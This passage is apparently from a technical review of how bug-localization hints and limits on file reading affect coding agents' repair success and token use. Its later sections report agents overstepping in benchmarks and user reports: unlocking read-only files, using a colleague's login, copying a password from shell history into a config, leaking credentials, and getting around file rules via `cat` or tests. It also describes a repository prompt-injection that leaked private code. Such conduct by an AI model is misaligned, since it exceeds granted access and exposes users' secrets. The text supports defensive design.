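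The researchers also read 40 runs in which none of the suggested locations was correct. In 23 of them, the agent made its main edit in the suggested code anyway, and nine of those patches passed the tests. In the other 17, the agent made its main edit elsewhere, and 13 passed. The runs that left the suggested code passed much more often, though their bugs may also have been easier.

### Tokens saved and tokens spent

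An agent that starts in the right place can use fewer tokens searching, but the localizer uses tokens too. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the hint reduced the repair agent's own token use in 16 of 18 comparisons. With the localizer's tokens included, the total rose in 13 of the 18. The table gives some of these results, with one from Tamoyan and colleagues at the end. All are averages per task on SWE-bench Verified.

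| Repair model and localizer | Tokens without hint | Repair tokens with hint | Total including localizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, LocAgent | 139,000 | 123,000 | 183,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OrcaLoca | 139,000 | 130,000 | 319,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, LocAgent | 574,000 | 402,000 | 819,000 |
| DeepSeek-v4 Flash, LocAgent | 1,500,000 | 1,030,000 | 1,260,000 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SHERLOC | 1,157,000 | 568,000 | 597,000 |

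OrcaLoca used about 189,000 tokens and saved GPT-5.6 Luna 9,000. Luna uses so few tokens on its own that even a perfect hint couldn't save as many as OrcaLoca used. SHERLOC uses about 29,000 tokens per task, and the agents it helped were using between 617,000 and 3.2 million. Across all ten pairs of model and program, it reduced the tokens used before the first edit by 36.7% on average and the total by 23.1%, counting its own tokens. MiniMax-M2.5 used fewer tokens with SHERLOC but also fixed fewer bugs.

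Al Awad and Ivanov found that hints had no consistent effect on token use. Compared with no hint, the average run used about 7,000 fewer tokens with one localizer and 20,000 more with the other. Average running time fell by 101 seconds with the first and 52 seconds with the second.

Giving an agent the true location of a bug shows how many tokens it could save with a perfect localizer that used no tokens itself. For GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, Shi and colleagues found that providing the true files reduced repair tokens by 17.4%, and providing the true functions or classes reduced them by 26.7%. The largest saving from locations in their study, 39.2%, came from issues they had rewritten to remove clues about where the bug was. On 221 bug fixes from SWE-bench Pro, the savings were only 11.3% with files and 14.1% with functions or classes. Evidently, more of the work on Pro's multi-file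 tasks remains after the agent knows all the locations, even though these tasks would seem to benefit most from a list of files.

### Telling the agent why the code fails

A location doesn't tell the agent what is wrong there. For the calendar bug, a short description of the cause might say that the program rounds time-zone offsets to the nearest half hour. Shi and colleagues tested such descriptions with GPT-5.6 Luna. They had a model read the issue, the code and the reference patch, and write down the cause without naming a location or a fix. These are the resolve rates:

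| Tasks | No hint | True files | True functions | Cause only | True functions and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| Verified, location clues removed | 68.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 33.3% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro, bug fixes | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

SWE-bench Multimodal contains issues that include images, such as screenshots. On three of the four sets of tasks, telling the agent only the cause helped more than telling it the true functions, and telling it both helped most. The exception was Pro, where the hints differed by only a few tasks. Locations helped more when the issue gave fewer clues. The true files added 0.8 points with ordinary issues and 4.0 with the rewritten ones. A company whose bug reports are short and vague might therefore gain more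 from a localizer than tests on SWE-bench suggest.

These figures show the potential of a good explanation, since a model that has seen the fix can describe the cause far more reliably than one that hasn't. Its explanation may also reveal part of the fix. Tamoyan and colleagues went further and gave agents a full report that GPT-5.2 had written from the reference patch, including an idea for the solution. With this report, which contained much of the answer, MiniMax-M2.5's resolve rate in SWE-agent rose from 74.4% to 89.2%.

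SHERLOC generated its reports without access to the patch, and their explanations also seem to matter. With Qwen3-Coder-30B in SWE-agent, the full report raised the resolve rate from 44.7% to 54.0%, and a report without the proposed solution raised it to 50.8%. The experiment didn't test locations alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from telling the agent where to look.

### Why the studies disagree

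Several differences between the experiments help to explain why Shi and colleagues found no gain when others did.

A fixed pipeline usually can't recover from picking the wrong file, so better localization leads directly to more fixes. The gains in *RGFL* and *Beyond Localization* come from such pipelines. An agent with search tools can keep looking, and the agents in Shi and colleagues' experiment reached a changed file in nearly every run without help. A pipeline's gain therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the same list of suspected locations would help such an agent.

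In SHERLOC's results, the three models with the lowest resolve rates improved the most, while the best model got worse. But a low resolve rate doesn't guarantee that a localizer will help. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fixed only about 42% of the Defects4J bugs on its own, and all three localizers lowered that rate slightly. A hint about location can only help when the agent fails because it doesn't find the code or spends too long looking for it.

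SHERLOC may have helped Qwen3-Coder-Next, one of the weaker models, mainly by getting it to start editing. In Tamoyan and colleagues' data, the model changed an existing source file in only 305 of 500 tasks when it ran in SWE-agent without a hint. In about 281 of those 305, it changed a file that the developers had also changed, so it usually chose well when it made an edit. Tamoyan and colleagues explain the weaker models' gains somewhat differently, saying that these models had more room to improve because they often failed to edit the right file.

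Al Awad and Ivanov stopped every run after 30 minutes and counted unfinished runs as failures. Their runs without a hint took 11 to 16 minutes on average, so some of the slower ones probably ran out of time and could have succeeded if the agent had reached the right file sooner. Shi and colleagues allowed 250 steps, and their agents used fewer than 50 on average, so saving a step or two rarely decided the result.

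Tamoyan and colleagues tested how the quality of the hint affects agents by replacing SHERLOC's model with a smaller one, which lowered the share of tasks where it found a correct file from 88% to 79%. The original reports had raised the resolve rate of Qwen3-Coder-30B in OpenHands from 49.4% to 53.0%, but the weaker ones lowered it to 42.2%. When the researchers gave agents a report about a different, randomly chosen bug, the resolve rate fell in nine of ten cases, and for MiniMax-M2.5 in SWE-agent it dropped from 74.4% to 61.0%.

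They also had GPT-5.2 grade SHERLOC's reports against the reference patches. For Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, the 317 reports with good grades raised the resolve rate on their tasks from 74.8% to 80.4%, while the rest lowered it from 38.5% to 31.3% on the other tasks. The overall change was one point because these effects largely offset each other. An agent would do better with only the good reports, but that requires identifying them without the patch. In a first attempt, GPT-5.2 compared each report with five more from separate runs of the localizer and selected 281 to trust, 79% of which had good grades. The researchers didn't test whether this selection leads to more fixes, and the five extra runs would use up much of the token saving.

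SHERLOC's reports include a cause and a proposed fix, while Shi and colleagues gave the agent only the localizers' lists of locations. This difference could help explain SHERLOC's larger gains with weaker models. It may also explain MiniMax-M2.5's losses, since a confident but wrong explanation can mislead an agent more than a wrong file name can. TRAJEVAL's confirmation messages avoided this risk because they didn't explain the bug.

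These results give little reason to run a separate localizer on every bug when a strong agent already searches well. Shi and colleagues suggest using one only when the issue is vague or the agent is struggling, though they didn't test this.

### What advisory hints can't show about a hard limit

An agent that fixes as many bugs with an advisory list as without one may still have needed files outside the list. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna inspected 2.5 to 3.7 source files before its first edit even when it had a localizer's list. None of these studies blocked access to the unlisted files that agents opened, so they don't show which of those files the agents needed.

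Advisory experiments also don't show much of the damage that a wrong list could do. OrcaLoca gave GPT-5.6 Luna a list with no correct files on 40 of the 500 Verified tasks. The agent started from a listed file in 39 of them, and in 29 it later reached a file that the developers had changed. Under a hard limit, it could not have opened such a file in any of the 40. It might have found another fix in a listed file, as some agents did, but it could not have checked callers or followed the error outside the list. Lists with only some of the needed files would cause further failures, which these 40 cases don't include.

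A hard limit might also help by stopping an agent from reading irrelevant code, which an advisory list can't do. Zhao and colleagues' test with material from another issue shows how much such code can harm a patch.

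## Experiments that hide the rest of the repository

Advisory lists leave the rest of the repository readable, so some researchers instead hide everything outside a selection of code. This design comes closest to testing a hard limit. If the model still fixes the bug, the selection was enough for that model. If it fails on bugs it can fix with full access, the limit is hurting its performance.

A clean experiment would run the same agent on the same tasks, once with the whole repository and once with only the selected code, and let it run tests both times. Each existing experiment lacks part of this design. Some never measure the agent with full access, and others replace the agent with a single request for a patch.

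### Code that every successful run read

In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 848 issues in ten programming languages from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Agents with full access had solved each issue in at least two runs, using models that included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The reference set starts with the lines that every successful run read. Suppose two agents fix the calendar bug. One reads lines 1–80 of `zones.py` and the other lines 40–120, so lines 40–80 go into the set. If only one of them opens `format.py`, that file stays out. A language model then proposed additions from code that only some runs had read, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The final sets average 4.3 files and 1,578 lines, while the repositories average 759 files and 180,000 lines, not counting tests.

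These sets are larger than the fixes, which change 1.4 files on average, but they aren't the minimum an agent needs. Several agents may read the same file without needing it, and a line counts as read even if it only appears in search results. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that in successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 accessed 2.15 files on average and DeepSeek-V3.2 accessed 3.97. The sets may also leave out important code, because each run could have depended on code that the others didn't open.

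### Repair with only the selected code

Zhang and colleagues asked each search tool for the five most relevant regions of code, each a range of lines in one file. All the agents used GPT-5.4. The researchers compared the regions with the reference set, then used them in repair tests on 150 of the issues. They hid every unselected file and blanked out the unselected lines in the other files, which kept the line numbers the same. The agent program mini-SWE-agent then wrote a patch from the remaining code, and the benchmark tested the patch on the complete repository.

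| Source of the code | Reference files found | Reference lines found | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 92% | 95% | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 54% | 79% | 59.3% |
| Codex | 65% | 19% | 50.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 64% | 15% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 67% | 15% | 48.0% |
| OpenHands | 65% | 18% | 47.7% |
| OrcaLoca | 13% | 3% | 45.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 28% | 23% | 44.7% |
| LocAgent | 54% | 19% | 44.7% |
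| AweAgent | 68% | 14% | 41.3% |
| TF-IDF (word search) | 14% | 5% | 26.0% |
| Embedding search | 9% | 3% | 23.3% |
| BM25 (word search) | 8% | 2% | 12.7% |
| Random code | under 1% | under 1% | 4.7% |

The resolve rates are averages over two repair models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. One caption mentions only GPT-5.4, but no whole number of issues out of 150 rounds to 59.7%, while 179 of 300 runs does. The reference set therefore beat CoSIL by one run. It scores below 100% in the first two columns because the five-region cap cut off some of its code.

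The five general coding agents (Codex, mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, OpenHands and AweAgent) found about two thirds of the reference files but less than a fifth of the lines. With six different models, mini-SWE-agent never found more than 19% of the lines. These scores are low partly because the reference regions average more than 300 lines, longer than most functions. An agent that returns just the faulty function gets a low score even if nothing else in the region matters. The large regions also explain how the repair models could fix nearly half of the issues with so few of the reference lines.

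CoSIL found fewer of the reference files than the general agents did, but its selections led to more fixes. Zhang and colleagues credit its search through the code graph. Their case study suggests a simpler reason, that CoSIL returns whole files. In a scikit-learn task, the reference set had only 26 lines, in `supervised.py` and its test file. CoSIL returned all of `supervised.py` along with four irrelevant setup files. Most of the agents returned the function around the bug and a few other short passages.

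The results of 41% to 50% therefore come from limiting which lines the agent could read, which is much stricter than limiting which files. An agent that could read the same files in full would probably do better. CoSIL's result is decent evidence for showing whole files, though the experiment didn't test this separately.

OrcaLoca found only 13% of the reference files, yet the repair models resolved more issues with its selections than with AweAgent's, which contained 68%. This is hard to explain, though perhaps the 150 issues suited OrcaLoca unusually well. Whatever the reason, small differences between the agents probably mean little.

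### How much of the reference code is enough

To see when repair began to fail, Zhang and colleagues also showed the agent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the reference regions. In a second version, they replaced the missing regions with random code from elsewhere, so the total amount of code stayed the same. They tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini on two sets of 150 issues, one easier and one harder.

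On the easier issues, the resolve rate stayed low with up to half of the regions visible, then jumped as the visible share rose from 50% to 75%. A fix often seems to need several pieces of code together, so a list with half of them may help little more than an empty one. The average reference set has fewer than five regions, so the jump comes somewhere between seeing two of them and seeing three or four. On the harder issues the rate changed much less, presumably because the models couldn't fix many of them whichever regions they saw.

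Random code lowered the resolve rate by seven to nine points when none of the reference regions were visible, but did little harm once 75% of them were. Zhang and colleagues conclude that missing code matters more than irrelevant code, which favours a generous limit on how much code the agent reads.

This test of irrelevant code was quite mild, however. Random code filled only the remaining quarter at the 75% level, and there was none at 100%. An agent with full access to a repository faces far more irrelevant code. Random code is also easier to dismiss than code that looks relevant, such as the material from another issue that Zhao and colleagues used.

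On the easier issues, the agents did worse with 25% of the reference code than with none. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model with no code to read relies on its memory of these public projects, and that seeing a small part of the code disrupts this.

### Does a well-chosen limit still cost success?

An agent that saw only the reference code failed on about 40% of issues, even though other runs with full access had solved every one of them at least twice. The limit may have caused many of these failures, but some would have happened anyway, because a model that solves an issue once can easily fail on the next attempt. *SWE-Explore* doesn't report the resolve rate of the same two models in the same agent program with nothing hidden, so it's unclear how many failures the limit caused.

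The paper doesn't give the number of attempts per issue, so the average of 2.9 successful runs per issue gives only a rough estimate of the success rate with full access. If the researchers made five attempts, one for each model the paper names, the rate was 58%, and the limit doesn't seem to have reduced success. If they made four, the rate was 73%, and the limit seems to have reduced success substantially. Both estimates are also a little high, because the benchmark dropped every issue with fewer than two successes.

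The paper also leaves unclear whether the restricted agent could run tests, since it mentions an interface for this but never describes it. Hiding most of a program's files normally stops the program from running, so without such an interface the agent couldn't have reproduced the bug or checked its patch. In that case, some of the apparent harm from not reading files could come from being unable to run code. A practical system could limit what the agent reads and avoid this problem by running the tests on a complete copy of the repository that the agent can't read.

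*SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results with both restricted and full repository access, for 417 tasks from software that runs on graphics processors. In the restricted condition, the model received only the project's README and the non-test files that the reference patch changes, and wrote its patch in one pass. In the full-access condition, an agent could explore the whole repository, compile the code and run tests.

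| Model | Changed files only, one pass | Agent with full access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.5% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.3% | 55.3% |

Every model did better with full access, but hiding the other files was not the only cause of the gap. The restricted models also couldn't test their work, though they knew for certain which files to change. The restriction was the same for all four models, yet the gap ranges from 9 to 31 points. Much of it probably reflects how well each model writes code without testing it. For GPT-6 Astra, hiding the other files may account for only a few points, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the others.

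### Shortening files without hiding them

A tool can also reduce what an agent reads while leaving every file available. Wang, Shi and colleagues built such a tool (*SWE-Pruner*, 2026) because reading used about three quarters of the tokens in their agent runs.

Their tool sits between the agent and the files. When the agent runs a command such as `cat`, which prints a file, it can add a question. For the calendar bug, it might open `zones.py` and ask "How does the program look up an offset?" A small model with 0.6 billion parameters scores each line for relevance to the question, and the tool returns only the lines that score above a threshold. If the agent doesn't add a question, the tool returns the whole file.

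| Model | Version | Tasks resolved (of 500) | Tokens per task | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary | 353 | 911,000 | 51.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With SWE-Pruner | 360 | 701,000 | 41.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | Ordinary | 277 | 791,000 | 49.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | With SWE-Pruner | 283 | 488,000 | 36.6 |

Gains of six or seven tasks could easily be due to chance. The token savings of 23% and 38% are more convincing, and resolve rates clearly didn't collapse. In a comparison on 50 of the tasks, the ordinary agent solved 62% and SWE-Pruner 64%, while a tool that shortens text by deleting individual words solved 54% and one that returns fragments found by embedding search solved 50%. Each task counts for two percentage points here, so only the larger gaps are informative.

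None of this shows that an agent could do without the deleted lines, because it could always ask for them. Shortening text also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of files an agent opens. When GLM-4.6 answered questions about code with SWE-Pruner, it took more steps than without it and tended to explore more files, though it still used fewer tokens. A tool like this can't keep sensitive files away from a model, since the agent can turn it off by leaving out the question.

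### Whole files against fragments

*Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) compared hiding code with shortening it, using 300 recent Python issues, each from a different repository. GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 received an issue and a selection of code, then had to write one patch without opening more files or running tests.

Their own method, CQ2-CARE, selects the code in three steps:

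1. The model reads the issue and a list of file paths, and names the files that must change. It does this twice, independently.
2. The tool keeps the files that both answers name and shows them in full.
3. The model requests up to four searches, for example for the callers of a function. The tool adds short matching passages from up to eight other files.

With GPT-5.6, this gave an average of 1.7 whole files and passages from six others, about 13,800 tokens in all. The researchers held the competing methods to roughly the same number of tokens on each issue. The two reference conditions, one given the true files and the other given no code, had no token limit.

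| Method | What the model sees | Files to edit included (GPT-5.6) | Patches that apply (GPT-5.6) | Resolved, GPT-5.6 | Resolved, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True files | Every existing file the fix changes | 97% | 98% | 49.3% | 46.3% |
| CQ2-CARE | A few whole files and short passages | 79% | 98% | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| SweRank | Whole functions | 72% | 97% | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| SWE-Pruner | Files with lines removed | 77% | 93% | 41.7% | 39.3% |
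| LongCodeZip | Files with functions and blocks removed | 72% | 90% | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| BM25 | Whole files | 50% | 96% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | Files with words and symbols removed | 78% | 71% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| BM25 | Fragments | 58% | 87% | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| No code | The issue alone | 0% | 42% | 8.7% | 13.0% |

CQ2-CARE's lead over SweRank is too small to mean anything, and its lead over SWE-Pruner is statistically significant only with Claude. Its leads over the other methods are significant with both models.

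The weaker methods fail in two ways. BM25, a word search, often selects the wrong files. On more than a quarter of the issues, it selected no file that needed editing. LLMLingua-2 usually keeps the right files but damages their text, which matters because a patch has to quote the existing lines exactly. In one issue, from the publishing tool Twine, some error messages lack the `f` that Python needs before certain strings. LLMLingua-2 deleted some of the `f`s itself, so the model tried to correct a line that didn't exist in the real file.

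To test whether damaged text was the cause, Yang and colleagues deleted 20% of the tokens from every line of CQ2-CARE's selections. The share of patches that applied fell from 98% to 79%, and GPT-5.6's resolve rate from 43.7% to 34.0%. Removing whole blocks did not cause this harm when the input included the right files. LongCodeZip had a resolve rate of 44.7% when it started from CQ2-CARE's candidate files.

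Yang and colleagues tested models on text pruned by SWE-Pruner and on the same text with no lines removed. Pruning lowered the share of issues resolved from 46.3% to 41.7% with GPT-5.6 and from 43.0% to 39.3% with Claude. SWE-Pruner caused no loss in agents that could ask for the missing lines. Those agents were tested on different tasks and with different models, but the contrast fits the idea that removing code is safer when the agent can get it back.

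A slightly longer list of files helped GPT-5.6. When the tool kept every file that either of the two answers named, the average rose from 1.7 to 2.2 files and the resolve rate rose by four percentage points to 47.7%, close to the 49.3% with the true files. Claude already did as well with CQ2-CARE as with the true files, so finding the right files no longer limited its resolve rate.

An incomplete selection didn't always prevent a fix. With CQ2-CARE, GPT-5.6 received every line the reference patch changes on 70% of issues, and resolved 52% of those. On another 26%, it received a relevant file but not all of the changed lines, and resolved 28% of those. On the remaining 4%, it received no relevant file and resolved none. The issues with missing lines may have been harder, so the missing code probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

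Limiting a model to a single function leaves much less room for localization errors. Chen, Lao and colleagues compared older repair runs in which small models received either a whole file or one function. When the models saw only one function, about a quarter of attempts passed the tests if the localizer had picked the right function, but only two of 484 passed if it had picked the wrong one. When the models received the whole file, 15 of 117 attempts passed despite a wrong pick, because the model could find the right function itself. These were separate sets of runs on overlapping issues, but the difference is large.

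### The smallest selection that still works

An experimenter who knows the answer can search for the least code that a model needs. *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (Jia, Barr and Mechtaev, 2026) did this for bugs in 41 Python repositories. For each bug, they split the code that Agentless had selected into about 50 pieces, such as functions and class headers, and searched for any subset that let Qwen3-Coder-30B write a passing patch. They then used delta debugging to shrink that subset as far as it could.

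On average, about four of the 50 pieces remained. Data classes and type definitions were the most useful, with 39% of them remaining, compared with only 10% of the pieces on the call chain. This is further evidence that most of a function's neighbours in a call graph are optional. The results are skewed toward easy bugs, since the search found a working subset for only 3,157 of the 10,000 bugs in the sample. The minimal subset also isn't unique, because two different helper functions may each give the model enough information.

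Jia and colleagues used these examples to train a model, SWEzze, that selects code without knowing the fix. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified in the Agentless pipeline, which can't look up anything else. Every prompt included the code that Agentless had chosen for editing, and only the supporting code varied.

| Repair model | No supporting code | All supporting code | SWEzze's selection, about a sixth |
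|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 38.6% | 40.0% | 42.0% |

Removing all the supporting code lowered the score by at most 1.6 points, and a careful selection of it did better than the full amount. The models may have remembered these well-known tasks and so needed the supporting code less than they would elsewhere. A selection that is too narrow can also mislead the model. In a Django task about setting the maximum length of a username field, two other tools kept little more than a single function containing a check for hidden fields. The model copied the check into its patch, where it didn't belong, and the tests failed. The same model fixed the bug when it had all of the supporting code and when it had none.

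## Evidence on setting and enforcing a reading limit

An agent fixes fewer bugs when a reading limit hides code it needs. Whether the limit is still worthwhile depends on how much harm agents do by reading too widely, and on whether a limit can restrain an agent that is trying to finish its task. Evidence on both comes from users' complaints and from tests that give agents a chance to do more than they are allowed to.

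### What users report

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most were GitHub issues. In 207 of them, the agent did harm or someone demonstrated an attack. Overwriting or otherwise changing files made up 44% of these cases, deletion made up 39%, and leaked secrets, the only group mainly about reading, made up 17%.

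In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder. One agent that was supposed to find a database file in the project searched the user's entire home directory. Another printed three credential files in the conversation, exposing at least eight access tokens and passwords. Limiting which source files an agent may open would have stopped both, but so would a much simpler rule keeping the agent inside the project folder.

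These reports can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and GitHub Copilot in 28, but that may only reflect how many people use each and where they complain. People are also more likely to report visible damage. An agent that opens an irrelevant source file breaks nothing, so hardly anyone would notice. Leaks of secrets can also go unnoticed. In 8% of the reports that show whether the affected user noticed the harm, the user never did, and those reports came from security researchers.

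The reports are better evidence of how limits fail. In 77 of them, a rule covered the agent's file tools but not its shell commands, so an agent that couldn't open a file with the reading tool could print it with `cat`. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

### Tests of whether agents stay within the task

Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents overstep on harmless requests. Few of the violations they count are clearly about reading too much.

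Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, put agents in small folders that contain traps. In one scenario, the user wants a folder tidied, and the only copy of the production passwords is among the rubbish. The researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, with and without an explicit statement of what the agent may do. Removing the statement raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

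The effect was much smaller in a larger set of 500 scenarios, where the researchers also varied things like the wording and the number of files. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 11.8% of these runs with an explicit boundary and 14.4% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent program mattered more, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepping in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The researchers had turned off approval prompts, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

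This benchmark counts a read as a violation only if it touches a place that the researchers had listed as sensitive, such as SSH keys or the shell's command history, so opening an unrelated source file never counts. In a repeat of the main experiment, the published rates work out to 62 violations by Claude Code, eight of them in scenarios about collecting credentials. Even those eight can involve writing as well as reading. In one run, the user wanted a service deployed, and the agent searched the command history for a database password, copied it into a settings file and deployed the service.

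*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing, moving, deleting and running code from 115 repositories. The most common violation was "File Read", which occurred in up to 98.5% of runs for one pairing of agent program and model. This measure combines reading files beyond the required set with failing to read files in it, and the paper doesn't report the two separately. Based on manual inspection of runs, the paper attributes the violations mainly to agents failing to read required files. For example, agents moved functions without opening the files that used them.

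Do and colleagues warn about one-hop limits. They gave agents a tool that lists the files a given file imports directly, and they report that an agent may take this list as complete and miss code it needs further away.

The most recent of the three is from November 2026. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and cut each one off partway. Another model then continued the session, playing the user and making up the results of the agent's commands. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three scenarios:

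| Scenario | Violation | Violations per 100 sessions, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is within reach | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
| The file to edit is read-only | Unlocking it or getting around the lock | 87 to 94 |
| The user only asks questions | Doing anything beyond reading | 6 to 31 |

None of these scenarios tests whether an agent reads too much source code, and the third explicitly allows reading. The second is still relevant to a hard limit because the agents treated the lock as a fault to repair. When the project's instructions said not to edit read-only files or change their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped getting around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. Agents may well react the same way to a file they can't read. The agent should therefore be told that a hard limit is deliberate,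 and it should not be able to change the software that enforces the limit.

### Three ways to use a list of likely files

A list of likely files can serve as an advisory limit, as a hard limit or as the basis for a compromise, staged widening. In staged widening, the agent starts with a small set of readable files and can add others by giving a reason. If a localizer returns `parse.py` and `zones.py` for the calendar bug, the steps could be:

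1. **Seed files.** The software makes the localizer's files readable, along with any that appear in a stack trace or failing test. Here these are `parse.py` and `zones.py`.
2. **One hop.** It adds the seed files' direct neighbours in the call graph, `cli.py`, `format.py` and `units.py`.
3. **Further requests.** The agent can see the names of the other files but not their contents. It asks for `docs/timezones.md` because the page lists the formats the library accepts. The software grants requests for ordinary files automatically and refers sensitive ones to a person.
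4. **Log.** The software records each request, the reason, the decision and whether the agent went on to edit the file.

The agent always has to request the documentation page, because no call or import leads to it. After many bugs, the repository's owner could check the log for files that agents repeatedly request and add those to the starting set.

Requiring the agent to state a reason for each request offers little protection by itself, since a language model can write a plausible reason for reading any file. If the software grants every request, staged widening is only an advisory limit with a log. If a person has to approve every request, they will probably stop reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. It makes sense to require human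 approval only for the few files where a mistake would be serious.

YoloFS, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, does much of this. It is a layer between the agent and the computer's files, and its user can set a rule for any file or folder, such as "allow", "ask" or "deny". When a command tries to open a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the file's path and what the command wants to do with it. The user can answer once or set a rule for the future. The rule applies whichever command opens the file, so the agent can't get around it by using `cat`. YoloFS also logs each request, refusal and rule change, though it doesn't require the agent to give a reason.

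In tests of YoloFS, the agent could use project files freely and needed permission to open files elsewhere. Claude Code completed 99% of 112 simple file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the user had to respond 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. The test software approved every request, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would make good decisions. It also doesn't show how widening access in stages would affect bug fixing, because the tasks were single operations such as copying a file.

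An agent can also get around a reading limit by running tests. If the tests run on a complete copy of the repository, the agent can write one that opens a hidden file and prints its contents. To prevent this, the system would have to keep sensitive files out of that copy or restrict the test output that the agent sees.

### How many fixes widening could recover

There seems to be no controlled test of staged widening on bug fixes, but a calculation shows what it would need to achieve. Suppose a limit covers everything the agent needs with a probability of 0.66, as in the earlier example of a four-file fix. Suppose also that the agent fixes 60% of bugs when the limit covers everything and 5% when it doesn't. Under a hard limit, the success rate is:

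```
0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.05 = 0.41
```

Now suppose the agent can ask for more files and obtains all the missing ones in 80% of the cases where the limit left something out. The chance that it can read everything it needs rises to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.80 = 0.932, and the success rate becomes:

```
0.932 × 0.60 + 0.068 × 0.05 = 0.56
```

If full access gives a success rate of 0.60, the hard limit costs 19 percentage points and staged widening costs four.

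These inputs are illustrative. The 60% and 5% are close to what *SWE-Explore* found when models saw the reference code or random code. But 5% may be too low when only some of the needed code is missing. In the experiment with CQ2-CARE, GPT-5.6 still resolved 28% of the issues for which it had a relevant file but not all of the changed lines. The next table repeats the calculation with both figures:

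| Incomplete limits that the agent repairs | Success rate if 5% succeed without the missing files | If 28% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None (hard limit) | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The 80% is the least certain input. The closest evidence comes from the advisory experiments, where GPT-5.6 Luna reached a changed file in 29 (73%) of the 40 tasks for which its list was entirely wrong. However, the agent could open any file without asking, and reaching one changed file doesn't mean finding them all. An agent also has to realize that something is missing before it can ask. In the calendar example, it could fix the arithmetic and pass the tests without ever thinking of the documentation.

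### Should ordinary source code be restricted at all?

One view is that reading source code is a normal part of diagnosis and uses few resources. If an agent opens `format.py` and finds that the fault isn't there, it has used some tokens and changed nothing. Several earlier results support this view. People who reviewed agents' file accesses judged 93% of them helpful, and in *SWE-Explore* missing code did more harm than random extra code. Security researchers mostly treat such reading as normal. Qu and colleagues don't count it as a violation, and YoloFS allowed it without requiring permission in its tests.

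The opposing view is that agents should read only what the task needs, because repositories also hold credentials and personal data. Nobody can undo an agent's reading of a password the way a developer can restore a deleted file from a backup. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which an instruction hidden in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

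It is harder to establish how often repositories contain such material. Qu and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which counted 12.8 million secrets exposed on public GitHub in 2023. The problem is therefore common, but the count doesn't measure what share of repositories has it, and private repositories may be quite different.

The second argument is strong for passwords and customer records but weak for a file like `format.py`. Hiding `format.py` doesn't protect a password stored elsewhere, and an agent can probably fix most bugs without reading a password file. Most projects are therefore better off leaving ordinary code open and blocking sensitive files. But if the code itself is confidential, such as a trading algorithm that only a few employees may see, a narrow limit may be worth some lost fixes.

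### Why relevance doesn't measure sensitivity

A localizer can't identify sensitive files, because it estimates how likely a file is to matter for a bug, not how much harm reading it could do. Suppose the calendar repository also contains `customers.csv`, which lists real customers with their addresses and time zones, and `.env`, a settings file with a database password. Because the issue and several of the addresses mention Kathmandu, the localizer might rank `customers.csv` as relevant.

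| File | Relevance to the Nepal bug | Harm if exposed |
|---|---|---|
| `zones.py` | High | Low |
| `customers.csv` | High in a word search | High |
| `report.py` | Low | Low |
| `.env` | Low | High |

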